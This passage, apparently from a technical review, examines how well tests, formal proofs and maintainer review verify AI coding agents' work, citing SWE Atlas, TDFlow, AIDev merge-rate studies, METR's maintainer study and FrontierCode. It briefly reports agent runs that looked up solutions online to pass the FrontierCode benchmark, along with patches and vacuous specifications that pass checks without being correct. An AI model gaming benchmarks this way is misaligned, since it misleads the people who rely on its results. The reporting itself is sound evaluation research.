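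*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser form of this check for its 90 test-writing tasks, which come from real open-source projects. The agent's tests must pass on the working code, then fail once the researchers replace the relevant code with a stub that does nothing. A model grader also assesses whether the agent's list of its tests is accurate, and whether the tests cover every required case on a checklist written by software engineers.

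In one task, the function under test processes incoming mail for paperless-ngx, a document archive. The stub replaces the whole function with `return 0`. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote tests using messages that the program had already seen, for which the function should return 0 and do nothing else. These tests passed on both the working code and the stub. The reference tests used messages that the function should mark as read, delete or move, so they failed on the stub. In the delivery example, a test that checked only the order of 80 would also pass if the whole function were `return 0`.

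Raghavendra and colleagues repeatedly found that even the strongest models wrote many tests that examined too little of the result. The tests covered what the code should do, but rarely what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex scored highest for test writing, at 44.4%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. Better models wrote fewer, more precisely targeted tests. These scores date from spring 2026, and each new version of Claude Opus over the preceding eight months had improved on the last, so newer models probably do better.

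The benchmark's own check has two gaps. Tests can catch a fault as large as a stub that does nothing and still miss a small one such as `> 50`. The check also requires tests to pass on the existing code, so a test that exposes a real bug in that code counts as a failure. Before Django's fix, an agent's correct test for names ending in a newline would have failed this requirement. A team that wants missing tests written to find bugs should therefore have a person look at the tests that fail.

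The 70 refactoring tasks in *SWE Atlas* show the opposite problem. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. The existing tests establish only that behaviour stayed the same, which is also true if the agent does nothing. With tests alone, every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks. Pass rates were roughly 15 to 40 points lower on the checklist, which covers whether the agent removed the duplication and the obsolete code. Opus 4.7 in Claude Code had the best overall score, 48.6%. One task was to replace two old methods with a single new one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left the old ones in place. The attempt failed a hidden test, but for a separate fault in how the new method reused earlier results.

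Larger refactorings were generally harder, but scores rose slightly for the largest, many of which were mass renames. This fits Spotify's experience and Cognition's advice, since a long, repetitive change can be easier than a short one that requires design decisions.

### Proofs as the strictest check

A formal proof can show that a program has a given property for every input. Someone first writes the property in a precise mathematical language, and the agent then writes the proof. The kernel of a proof assistant such as Rocq or Lean, a small trusted program, checks each step and accepts or rejects the proof, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it.

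Until recently, formal proofs about code took experts years, which ruled them out for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs these tests for many open-source libraries. Claude's task was to prove that no input up to a fixed size would cause a crash, whereas fuzz tests cover only the inputs tried.

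EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property proved for 239 entry points, places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. On every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. The work took a few weeks, and Anthropic also published properties that it could not prove.

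OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the library libexpat that let certain inputs overrun a memory buffer. The proofs don't cover faults that involve several threads, libraries loaded while the program runs, or misbehaving hardware.

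So does everything else that a user might want from the software. Django's old username pattern never crashed, so it would satisfy a no-crash property. Ruling out the trailing newline takes a different property, and the obvious first attempt is too weak:

- "If the validator accepts a name, the name contains no newline." A validator that rejects every name satisfies this.
- Add "the validator accepts every non-empty name made only of letters, digits and the permitted symbols." A validator that also accepts spaces satisfies both.
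- "The validator accepts a name exactly when it is non-empty and contains only letters, digits and the permitted symbols." This rules out both mistakes, provided that the list of symbols is right.

The last version is almost a second copy of the program.

A property can also be empty, so that proving it establishes nothing about the code. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examines code that models wrote in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A Dafny programmer states what must be true when a piece of code finishes. If the programmer defines a "valid" result by a condition that is always true, Dafny accepts the proof. The paper proposes a simple filter that requires each program's stated guarantee to refer to at least one definition in a separate specification. The filter catches programs with no guarantee, but it misses guarantees whose definitions are always true.

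An agent that writes both the property and the proof could succeed by choosing an easy property. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) separates the two jobs. A person guides one agent in writing the specification, and other agents then write proofs that count only if Lean's kernel checks them against the approved version. The Google researchers used this method to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody needs to read. The human work shifts to the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that the proofs rest on and people have to trust.

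Even a careful specification may not match the behaviour it describes. OpenNET describes a further part of Anthropic's project, in which Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and a proof that it follows the behaviour of CPython, the standard interpreter. The team also ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 programs on which they differed were all known edge cases. The proof relied on a written account of Python's behaviour, and only the comparison could test whether that account was accurate.

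The word "verified" can also cover less than a buyer assumes. In October 2025, two companies announced a project to prove the correctness of all core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, explains that the work established strong security properties for certain parts of the system.

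Enthusiasm for proofs grew in September 2026, after Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, described using Claude to find timing bugs with formal tools. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) replied that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". Wayne teaches TLA+, a language for describing system designs, and points out that it cannot express some properties. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells verification services, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. They still consider formal methods worthwhile without a complete specification, because describing code formally forces people and models to spell out their assumptions. Cherny's short prompts led to 16 bug-fixing pull requests, although nobody had proved the whole program correct.

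## Do agents succeed more often when a check exists?

In experiments on bug reports, agents solve more tasks when someone who knows the right behaviour has already written a test for it. Tests that agents write for themselves have made no measurable difference. Evidence from real projects is harder to interpret, because maintainers often accept agents' documentation, which has few automatic checks, and reject their bug fixes more often, though these usually have several.

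### With human tests and without them

TDFlow is a system that repairs bugs by working towards a given set of tests. Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025), in *TDFlow*, divided the work among AI agents with narrow jobs:

1. A patch writer reads the issue, the failing tests and the code, then proposes a patch. It cannot edit files or run commands itself.
2. The system applies the patch and runs all the tests. If the patch doesn't fit the code, a repair agent corrects it.
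3. For each test that still fails, a debugging agent steps through the program and writes a report on the cause.
4. The patch writer reads these reports along with its earlier attempts and proposes a new patch to the original code.

The cycle runs up to ten times. If no patch passes everything, the system submits the one that passes the most reproduction tests without breaking a regression test.

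Han and colleagues ran TDFlow on SWE-bench Verified both with the human-written tests that the benchmark normally hides and with tests TDFlow had to write itself from the issue. TDFlow ran mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5, but Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the tests when the human-written ones were not provided.

| What TDFlow worked towards | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written tests | 94.3% | $1.01 |
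| Human-written tests, without the debugging agents | 87.2% | $0.73 |
| Its own tests | 68.0% | $4.12 |
| Its own tests, counting only tasks where all of them were valid | 93.3% | not given |

The paper's introduction gives 69.8% instead of 68.0%. A test was valid if it failed on the original code and passed on the human fix. TDFlow solved fewer tasks as the share of invalid tests rose, and far fewer when none of its tests were valid.

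With human-written tests, TDFlow could see the tests that would grade it, so its 94.3% measures how often it can make known tests pass. When it scored 68.0% with its own tests, it had to work out from the issue what the hidden tests would require. Some of the 26-point gap therefore comes from information missing from the issue. In the SWE-bench task that required a warning in exact words, for example, an agent could copy the wording from the test but would have to guess it from the issue alone. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified to exclude such tasks but later found that many remained. A visible test both clarifies the request and makes the result checkable, and this comparison can't separate the two benefits.

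The 93.3% figure avoids part of this problem because the grading tests stayed hidden. But a model that writes valid tests for an issue has probably understood the issue, which may have been easy or clearly written. TDFlow might have solved many of those tasks without any tests.

TDFlow could not run 45 of the 500 tasks because it has to run and debug each test separately. If the 94.3% success rate leaves those tasks out, as the equivalent figure for a smaller benchmark does, TDFlow solved about 86% of the full set. The $1.01 cost excludes the time people spent writing the tests. Han and colleagues cite a study of four teams at IBM and Microsoft in which writing tests before code reduced defects by up to 90% but lengthened development by up to 35%.

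Other systems often failed even when they had the tests that would grade them. Han and colleagues gave the human tests for the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite to four rival systems, all running on the older GPT-4.1. OpenHands solved 47.8% of the tasks, ExpeRepair 48.6%, SWE-agent 49.0% and Agentless 61.0%, compared with 88.8% for TDFlow. Agentless had an advantage over the other three because it generated up to 40 patches per task and used the human tests to pick one. Han and colleagues ran the comparison themselves with each rival's default settings, and they left out 91 OpenHands runs that failed during evaluation. Newer models may need less help to use a test well.

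When it wrote its own tests, TDFlow did worse than the best systems of the time that worked without human tests. Han and colleagues mainly blame the decision not to let TDFlow change a test once it has one, which means it keeps trying to pass a test even if the test is wrong. This fits the experiment by Tao and colleagues described earlier, in which poor tests lowered an agent's success rate and better ones raised it. That experiment also gives a cleaner estimate of what a good test adds, because the grading tests stayed hidden throughout. The gain was about four points, much less than TDFlow's 26, and some of it may reflect the stronger model that wrote the better tests.

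### When the agent writes its own tests

Many coding agents write tests without being asked. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether these tests help, using 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. The setup was deliberately simple, and agents could only type commands. The standard instructions recommended testing unusual cases but let each model decide whether and how to do so.

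The first 3,000 runs covered six models on all 500 tasks. How often a model wrote test files did not predict how many tasks it solved:

- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files on 83.6% of tasks and solved 74.4%.
- GPT-5.2 wrote them on 2.4% and solved 71.8%.
- Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

Comparing different models cannot show whether writing tests helps any one of them, since the models differ in many other ways. Within each model, the share of tasks with new tests differed little between solved and unsolved tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote test files on 84.9% of the tasks it solved and 79.7% of those it did not. Across all models, agents ran their new tests an average of 6.5 times on tasks they failed to solve and 4.8 times on tasks they solved. This probably means that hard tasks lead to more testing, not that testing causes failure.

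In the other 2,000 runs, Chen and colleagues changed the instructions. They told two models to write at least one test file and two others to write none, then compared each run with the same model's earlier run on the same task.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks where it started or stopped as told | Tasks solved, before and after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 and 359 | +9.0% |
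| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 and 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317 and 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300 and 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in tasks solved was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 27 tasks it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved before. Kimi processed about half as much text when it wrote no tests as when it tested as usual.

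These results do not prove that an agent's own tests are useless. Both models that stopped writing tests solved slightly fewer tasks, and for Kimi the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. On the 373 tasks where DeepSeek stopped writing test files as told, it failed 49 that it had solved before and solved 28 that it had failed before. Better results on other tasks partly offset this loss in its total. Each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions, so some of these changes are due to chance. Some of the earlier runs also used slightly different software.

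The experiment also did not compare having a check with having none, because agents told not to write test files could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code. Much of the test code that agents normally wrote was not a check in the strict sense. An assertion makes a test fail if a condition is false, while a print statement only displays a value for someone to read. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 solved, its test files contained an average of about 20 print statements and five assertions. Such a file helps the agent see what the program does, but it can't by itself show whether the patch is correct.

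A simple explanation for the results of both studies is that a test written by someone who knows the correct behaviour gives the agent new information, while the agent's own tests tend to reflect its misunderstandings. If so, a team gains most from checks that come from outside the agent, such as an existing test suite, an older version of the program or a person who knows what the result should be.

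### Merge rates by type of task

Benchmarks like SWE-bench mainly cover bug reports that come with tests, so they can't measure how agents do on work without tests. Pull requests from real projects cover a wider range. Much of the research uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code (Dautovi and Wu, 2026, *VeeReview*). Most studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. A language model sorted these pull requests into types such as bug fixes and documentation.

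*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) calculated merge rates by type for 7,156 of the pull requests. It included only closed pull requests that had received a review or comment from someone other than the creator, in projects with permissive licences. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) used nearly all 33,596 and counted merged pull requests as a share of those submitted. It reported a separate rate for each agent. The last column below averages those rates, weighted by each agent's number of pull requests, so it may be off by about a percentage point.

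| Type of task | Usual automatic check | Merged, reviewed pull requests | Merged, all pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chores (routine upkeep) | Build and existing tests | 84.0% | 69% |
| Documentation | Few | 82.1% | 84% |
| Code style | Linter | 78.1% | 78% |
| CI configuration | A CI run | 75.0% | 79% |
| Build configuration | The build | 72.5% | 75% |
| Refactoring | Existing tests | 71.2% | 70% |
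| New features | Existing tests, plus any new ones | 66.1% | 71% |
| Bug fixes | Reproduction test and existing tests | 66.0% | 65% |
| Writing tests | A run of the new tests | 61.5% | 79% |
| Performance | Speed measurements | 55.4% | 55% |

Documentation is near the top of both columns and bug fixes are near the bottom, the opposite of what we would expect if automatic checks decided which work succeeds. Other rows fit that expectation better. CI and build configuration, which have a direct check, do fairly well, and performance work comes last in both columns. A later section covers what happened when researchers re-ran agents' performance fixes.

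The table cannot settle the question, because its second column describes what is usual for each type of task. The merge data do not show whether a particular task had a check or whether the agent could run it. Some bug fixes in the sample surely went to projects with no useful tests, and some documentation changes went to projects that automatically check for broken links or run the code examples.

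Some rows also depend heavily on which pull requests the researchers counted. Chores lead among reviewed pull requests but fall to 69% among all of them, while test-writing rises from 61.5% to 79%. The 79% is high mainly because Codex submitted 86% of all the test-writing pull requests, and projects merged 84% of those. If each of the five agents counted equally, the rate would be about 57%. The same calculation gives 75% for documentation and 58% for bug fixes, so documentation keeps its lead.

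The data in this part of AIDev end on 1 August 2025, and agents have improved since then. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that when OpenAI measured coding agents on its own research work, success rates generally rose during 2026 across several levels of task difficulty. The merge rates are therefore a better guide to how types of task compare than to how often a current agent succeeds. The ranking of task types may also have changed if agents improved faster on tasks that companies can check automatically during training.

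### Why does documentation do so well?

One possible explanation is that the agents with the highest merge rates happened to write more of the documentation. Rahman and colleagues' figures rule this out as the whole answer, because projects merged documentation more often than bug fixes for every agent:

| Agent | Documentation merged | Bug fixes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 92% | 82% |
| Claude Code | 75% | 57% |
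| Cursor | 74% | 68% |
| Devin | 71% | 43% |
| Copilot | 61% | 42% |

Documentation's success does not seem to come from a lack of scrutiny. Copilot's documentation changes drew an average of 1.85 human comments, compared with 1.04 for its bug fixes, and Devin's drew 1.00, compared with 0.32. Rahman and colleagues did find that 90.6% of all the pull requests received no review comments, so many maintainers merge or close agents' work without leaving written feedback. But documentation also did well in Pinna and colleagues' sample, where every pull request had received at least one review or comment.

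Pinna and colleagues point out that reviewers may still hold documentation to a lower standard. Mistakes in documentation usually do little harm. If an agent writes a clumsy sentence in an installation guide, the maintainer can accept it and improve it later, whereas a wrong bug fix may break programs that depend on the project. Merge rates cannot show how much the lower standard matters, because they do not count mistakes found after merging.

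Size may contribute too. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that unmerged pull requests tend to change more lines and files. The difference is modest. In a random pair of one merged and one unmerged pull request, the unmerged one changes more lines about 58% of the time. Documentation changes could benefit if they tend to be smaller, but the merge rates by type don't account for size.

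Projects also differ greatly in how they treat agents' work. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites research in which differences between projects accounted for much of the variation in how smoothly pull requests went through, especially those from agents, even after allowing for each codebase's size and age. Merge rates can also depend heavily on which projects and contributors are sampled. Projects merged 59% of Claude Code's pull requests in AIDev, while *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a rate of 83.8% in a different sample of 567, which included only people who had also submitted work to the same project without the agent. Part of that gap arises because the second sample left out pull requests that were still open. If projects that accept agents' work more readily also receive more documentation from agents, documentation would have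 a higher merge rate even if the work were no better.

Another possibility is that people can check documentation quickly by reading it. A maintainer who knows the software can often tell within a minute whether a paragraph is right, while a ten-line bug fix may require an hour of tracing through the code. Quick review would also help explain why style changes and routine chores have high merge rates among reviewed pull requests. If so, an easy check matters whether a person or a program does it. This explanation fits the data but remains a guess, because none of these studies measured how long reviewers took to judge each type of change.

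Whatever the causes, the documentation figures count against the strongest form of the rule, because projects accept a great deal of agents' work that no program could have passed or failed. The figures are weaker evidence against the milder claim that a check improves an agent's chances on a given task. Testing that claim would require comparing similar tasks in the same project, some with a check the agent can run and some without.

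### Why maintainers reject agents' changes

Several research teams have read rejected pull requests to find out why maintainers turned them down. If failing checks were the main obstacle, they should account for many of the rejections.

*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) covers 3,225 closed bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Projects had rejected 46.4% of them, and the researchers examined 306 of those rejections. A failed CI run or test was the reason in 6.9% of cases. Another 17.3% had closed automatically after inactivity, 7.5% involved an agent that crashed, became unreachable or produced faulty output, and 5.6% were incorrect or incomplete. The researchers could find no clear reason for 49.3%.

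Other samples give different shares for failing checks:

- *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) attributes 18.1% of unmerged bug fixes to failing tests and a further 2.1% to failed builds. This sample includes Codex, which Abujadallah and colleagues left out.
- Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 rejected pull requests of all types and put CI and test failures at 17%.
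- *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) gives 4.1% for security-related changes, a figure that also includes changes with too few tests.

Failing checks thus account for between one rejection in 25 and one in five. The true share could be higher, because many maintainers give no reason, as with 64.1% of the 92 rejected pull requests in Watanabe and colleagues' sample. The researchers also had to make judgement calls. In Abujadallah and colleagues' study, two people working separately disagreed about 93 of the 306 cases, and a third person settled them.

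Many of the known reasons for rejecting pull requests are unrelated to whether the code works. Ehsani and colleagues found that 38% of rejected pull requests were closed without any meaningful human response, 23% duplicated work in another pull request, and 4% added a feature that the maintainers did not want. Even a perfect test suite would not have changed the outcome for these. In Watanabe and colleagues' sample, 5.4% of the rejected pull requests were not failures, because they existed only to start an automatic check and nobody meant to merge them.

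In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests to try to separate the agent's mistakes from other causes. They found clear signs that the agent had failed in 35.7%, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2% closed for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity. The remaining 33.1% had neither comments nor failed CI runs to explain the decision, so hidden check failures probably don't account for most of these. A merge rate therefore understates how often agents' code works.

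Pull requests with failed checks are still merged less often. Ehsani and colleagues estimated that each additional failed CI check lowers the odds of a merge by about 15%, after allowing for the size of the change and the amount of review. Starting from the overall merge rate of 71.5%, one more failed check would lower the chance of a merge to about 68%, and three more to about 61%. This is a modest difference for a signal that is supposed to separate good work from bad. The estimate may also overstate the effect of the check itself, because a change that fails CI often has other faults that a reviewer would notice anyway.

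Large changes seem especially likely to fail. In Abujadallah and colleagues' sample, the rejected fixes with technical problems, nearly all of them CI failures, had a median of 293 changed lines, compared with 103 for fixes rejected for an incorrect or unsuitable approach. The researchers recommend telling agents how to run the relevant tests, so that the agents can find such problems before a maintainer does, but did not test whether this works.

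Merged pull requests are also hard to interpret. Peralta and colleagues examined 364 of them and found that 79.1% were merged without visible feedback or changes from a reviewer. In 7.7%, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 7.7% a reviewer added changes directly. These changes often added missing tests, corrected CI settings or brought the code into line with the project's conventions, and less often altered what the code did. A merge without comments may mean that the agent's work was excellent, that its passing checks satisfied the maintainer, or that the maintainer barely looked. Maintainers' verdicts on patches that had passed every test are a more direct measure, which a later section covers.

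### Do agents' changes come with tests?

An agent can also supply a check by adding tests to its pull request. Dautovi and Wu paired each of 1,454 agent pull requests from AIDev with a human one from the same project, made within 90 days of it and as close in size as possible. The agents' pull requests more often included tests (32.5% compared with 23.7%) and linked to an issue (29.7% compared with 11.6%). Watanabe and colleagues found a larger gap in testing for Claude Code. Of the merged pull requests they classified, 18.8% of the agent's involved work on tests, compared with 4.5% of those the same people made without it.

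Counting test files does not show whether the tests examine the change. Dautovi and Wu built VeeReview to judge this at four levels, from whether a change meets its stated requirement down to whether changed code has a unit test. A language model judged three levels, and a fixed rule judged the unit-test level by checking for a new test in the pull request or an existing test file with a matching name. Before starting, Dautovi and Wu predicted that agents would more often leave their changes without supporting evidence, but VeeReview's results showed the opposite at all four levels.

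Dautovi and Wu make clear that this result is unreliable. They had required VeeReview to agree with human judgements at least 80% of the time, but agreement ranged from 4% to 60%. The two people who made those judgements agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. When VeeReview ran again on identical pull requests, a quarter of its verdicts changed. The language model may also have been responding to the fuller descriptions and issue links that agents tend to provide, rather than to better testing.

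The fixed rule for unit tests avoids that last problem because it doesn't use the description. Under this rule, 57.7% of agents' code changes had a test, compared with 51.6% of people's. After Dautovi and Wu adjusted for size and issue links, the six-point difference shrank to about three points and could have been chance. When they also adjusted for whether the pull request included tests, the difference disappeared. The rule is also crude, since a test file with a matching name may not test the changed lines.

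In Dautovi and Wu's data, the group of agent pull requests that included tests more often was also merged more often, but the tests may have little to do with it. Pull requests that could not be paired with a human one included tests 45.8% of the time, and projects merged 79.4% of them, compared with 32.5% and 55.8% for those that could be paired. Codex wrote 78.5% of the unpaired group but only 29.5% of the paired one, and projects merge Codex's work more often for nearly every type of task. Dautovi and Wu did not study whether changes with better tests are more likely to be merged.

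## What can a green result fail to show?

A green result shows that a change gave the expected answers for the inputs tested. The change may still be wrong for other inputs, and the expected answers may be wrong. Maintainers also refuse many changes that pass every test. Red results can mislead too, because some tests fail on correct work and others fail by chance.

### The test oracle problem

A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. Software testers call the source of that answer an oracle. The test oracle problem is that someone must already know the right answer for every input tested, and for most software nobody has a complete list of right answers.

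Suppose a booking site refuses 29 February 2024 because its code treats no year as a leap year. An agent writes a fix, and two tests check it:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

assert is_leap(2024)
assert not is_leap(2023)
```

The first is a reproduction test, since it failed on the old code, and the second is a regression test. Both expected answers are right and the patch passes both tests, so SWE-bench would count the bug as resolved. But the site will now accept 29 February 2100, which won't exist because century years have a leap day only if they are divisible by 400.

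A test for 2100 would catch the mistake, but only if its author knows the rule about centuries. A programmer who thinks every fourth year is a leap year would write `assert is_leap(2100)`, which passes the wrong patch and fails a correct one. Adding tests therefore helps only when their expected answers are right. Fuzz tests need no expected answers, because a crash is a fault whatever the input, but they would not catch the leap-year mistake.

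Early audits of SWE-bench found many patches of this kind. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites two of these audits. In one, stricter retesting showed that 29.6% of apparently correct fixes were wrong or broke something else. In the other, a manual review reduced the share of tasks counted as solved by GPT-4 from 12.47% to 3.97%. Both audits cover models that are now old.

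### Would maintainers merge patches that pass?

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared SWE-bench Verified's test results with maintainers' judgements. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

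The maintainers saw each patch as a GitHub pull request in a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. They either accepted it or requested changes, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so maintainers' verdicts evidently vary a good deal.

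METR therefore scaled the results so that an acceptance rate of 68% counts as a full score and a rate of 34% becomes a score of 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers would have accepted about 23% of their patches, or about a third after the adjustment.

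METR concludes that roughly half of the patches that pass the tests would not be merged. The share is about 60% before the adjustment and just over 40% after it, based on the averages above.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good work from models as often as good work from people. It also depends on only 47 patches, and METR's margin of error excludes the uncertainty this adds. With a sample that small, the baseline could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but acceptance was below the automated score in all three projects.

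For each rejection, the maintainer chose one main reason: the patch did not fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The first two reasons describe faults in behaviour that the tests missed, as with the leap-year patch. The third concerns code quality, which tests do not measure.

The reasons patches fell short varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code than Anthropic's models.

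Some of the study's conditions favoured the models. METR removed leftover debugging files from their patches and asked maintainers to overlook missing tests. Other conditions counted against the models or made the reviews less realistic:

- The agents had one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer, whereas most human developers revise their work after feedback. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the faults and does not claim that the agents are incapable of mergeable work.
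- CI did not run on the old versions of the projects. Maintainers knew only that the patches had passed an automated grader.
- Maintainers may have guessed who wrote a patch from its style, or remembered the original fix.
- The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

A single attempt is realistic for a team that wants to merge an agent's first submission, but less so for one that sends review comments back to the agent. The study provides little evidence on whether the gap is closing with newer models. Across all five models, the gap widened by 9.6 points a year, but the trend was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that had led the field at their release.

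A smaller METR study from August 2025 looked at longer changes. The human solutions averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and Hypothesis, a Python testing tool, and ran the human developers' tests on the results. The agent never saw these tests, some of which required specialist knowledge. One task was to cut text by visible characters, and its 26 test cases included a family emoji, which counts as one character although Unicode encodes it as seven.

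The agent passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its pull requests and found none ready to merge, including four that had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting, lint or type errors, two had other quality problems and one had a fault in its core function. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, while the original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task.

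The study sampled only four pull requests, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. Part of the gap it found arose because nobody had required the agent to pass certain checks. Linters and type checkers can find formatting and type errors automatically, so a team can fix those errors before review.

### Newer models and FrontierCode

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Cognition, is the closest thing to a repetition with newer models. It describes a benchmark of 150 tasks written by the maintainers of 36 open-source projects. For each task, the maintainers listed their requirements for merging a change. Programs check some of these, such as whether the tests pass and how many lines changed, and model graders check others, such as readability. A patch that fails any essential requirement scores zero.

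The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. These are weighted scores, not merge rates. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes similar scoring for a later version, which also gives zero to runs that unfairly looked up a solution online. Because Cognition chose hard tasks and maintainers did not review each patch, we cannot tell from these scores whether METR's gap has closed.

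Newer models still write code that behaves correctly but falls short of a maintainer's standards. In one task, the agent had to send every warning through a new function called `LOG_WARNING`. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. Users see the same text either way, so a test of the output passes. But if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, each of these warnings will be split between two places.

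Many reviewers want more than a green result. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed CI. For refactoring, 146 were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones, and 21 were more willing. For added tests, the figures were 81 and 39. The order and wording of the questions may have exaggerated these differences.

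### Tests that reject correct work

METR assumed that maintainers would refuse any patch that failed the benchmark's tests. To check this, it had them review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark suggests that valid patches could fail the tests more often. Of the 138 tasks OpenAI re-examined, 35.5% had tests that required one particular implementation, and another 18.8% had tests for behaviour missing from the task description.

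The two results are compatible. OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up, and it counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct patch. METR looked at patches that tests had actually rejected. Its sample was small and not random, and one issue in 27 is statistically consistent with a true rate as high as one in five.

One of the faulty tasks comes from pylint, a Python linter. The issue is a request to make a diagram tool show the types that programmers have declared in their code. The human developer's solution added a function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name. If an agent solves the problem without a function of that name, the test file stops with an import error before testing what the agent's code does.

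*SWE-sweep* (2026) describes a newer benchmark whose creators screened out such tasks. For each of the 50 remaining tasks sampled, at least three of four human reviewers judged the tests appropriate, so careful screening seems to remove most of these faults.

A pass on an overly strict test can also be misleading. One Django task requires a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 added it, evidently from knowledge gained in training, since its written reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced the parameter in about version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

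SWE-Bench Pro has the same weakness. In OpenAI's audit, AI investigators and a researcher identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers identified 249. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones could score at most about 70%, so some of the passes must be on broken tasks.

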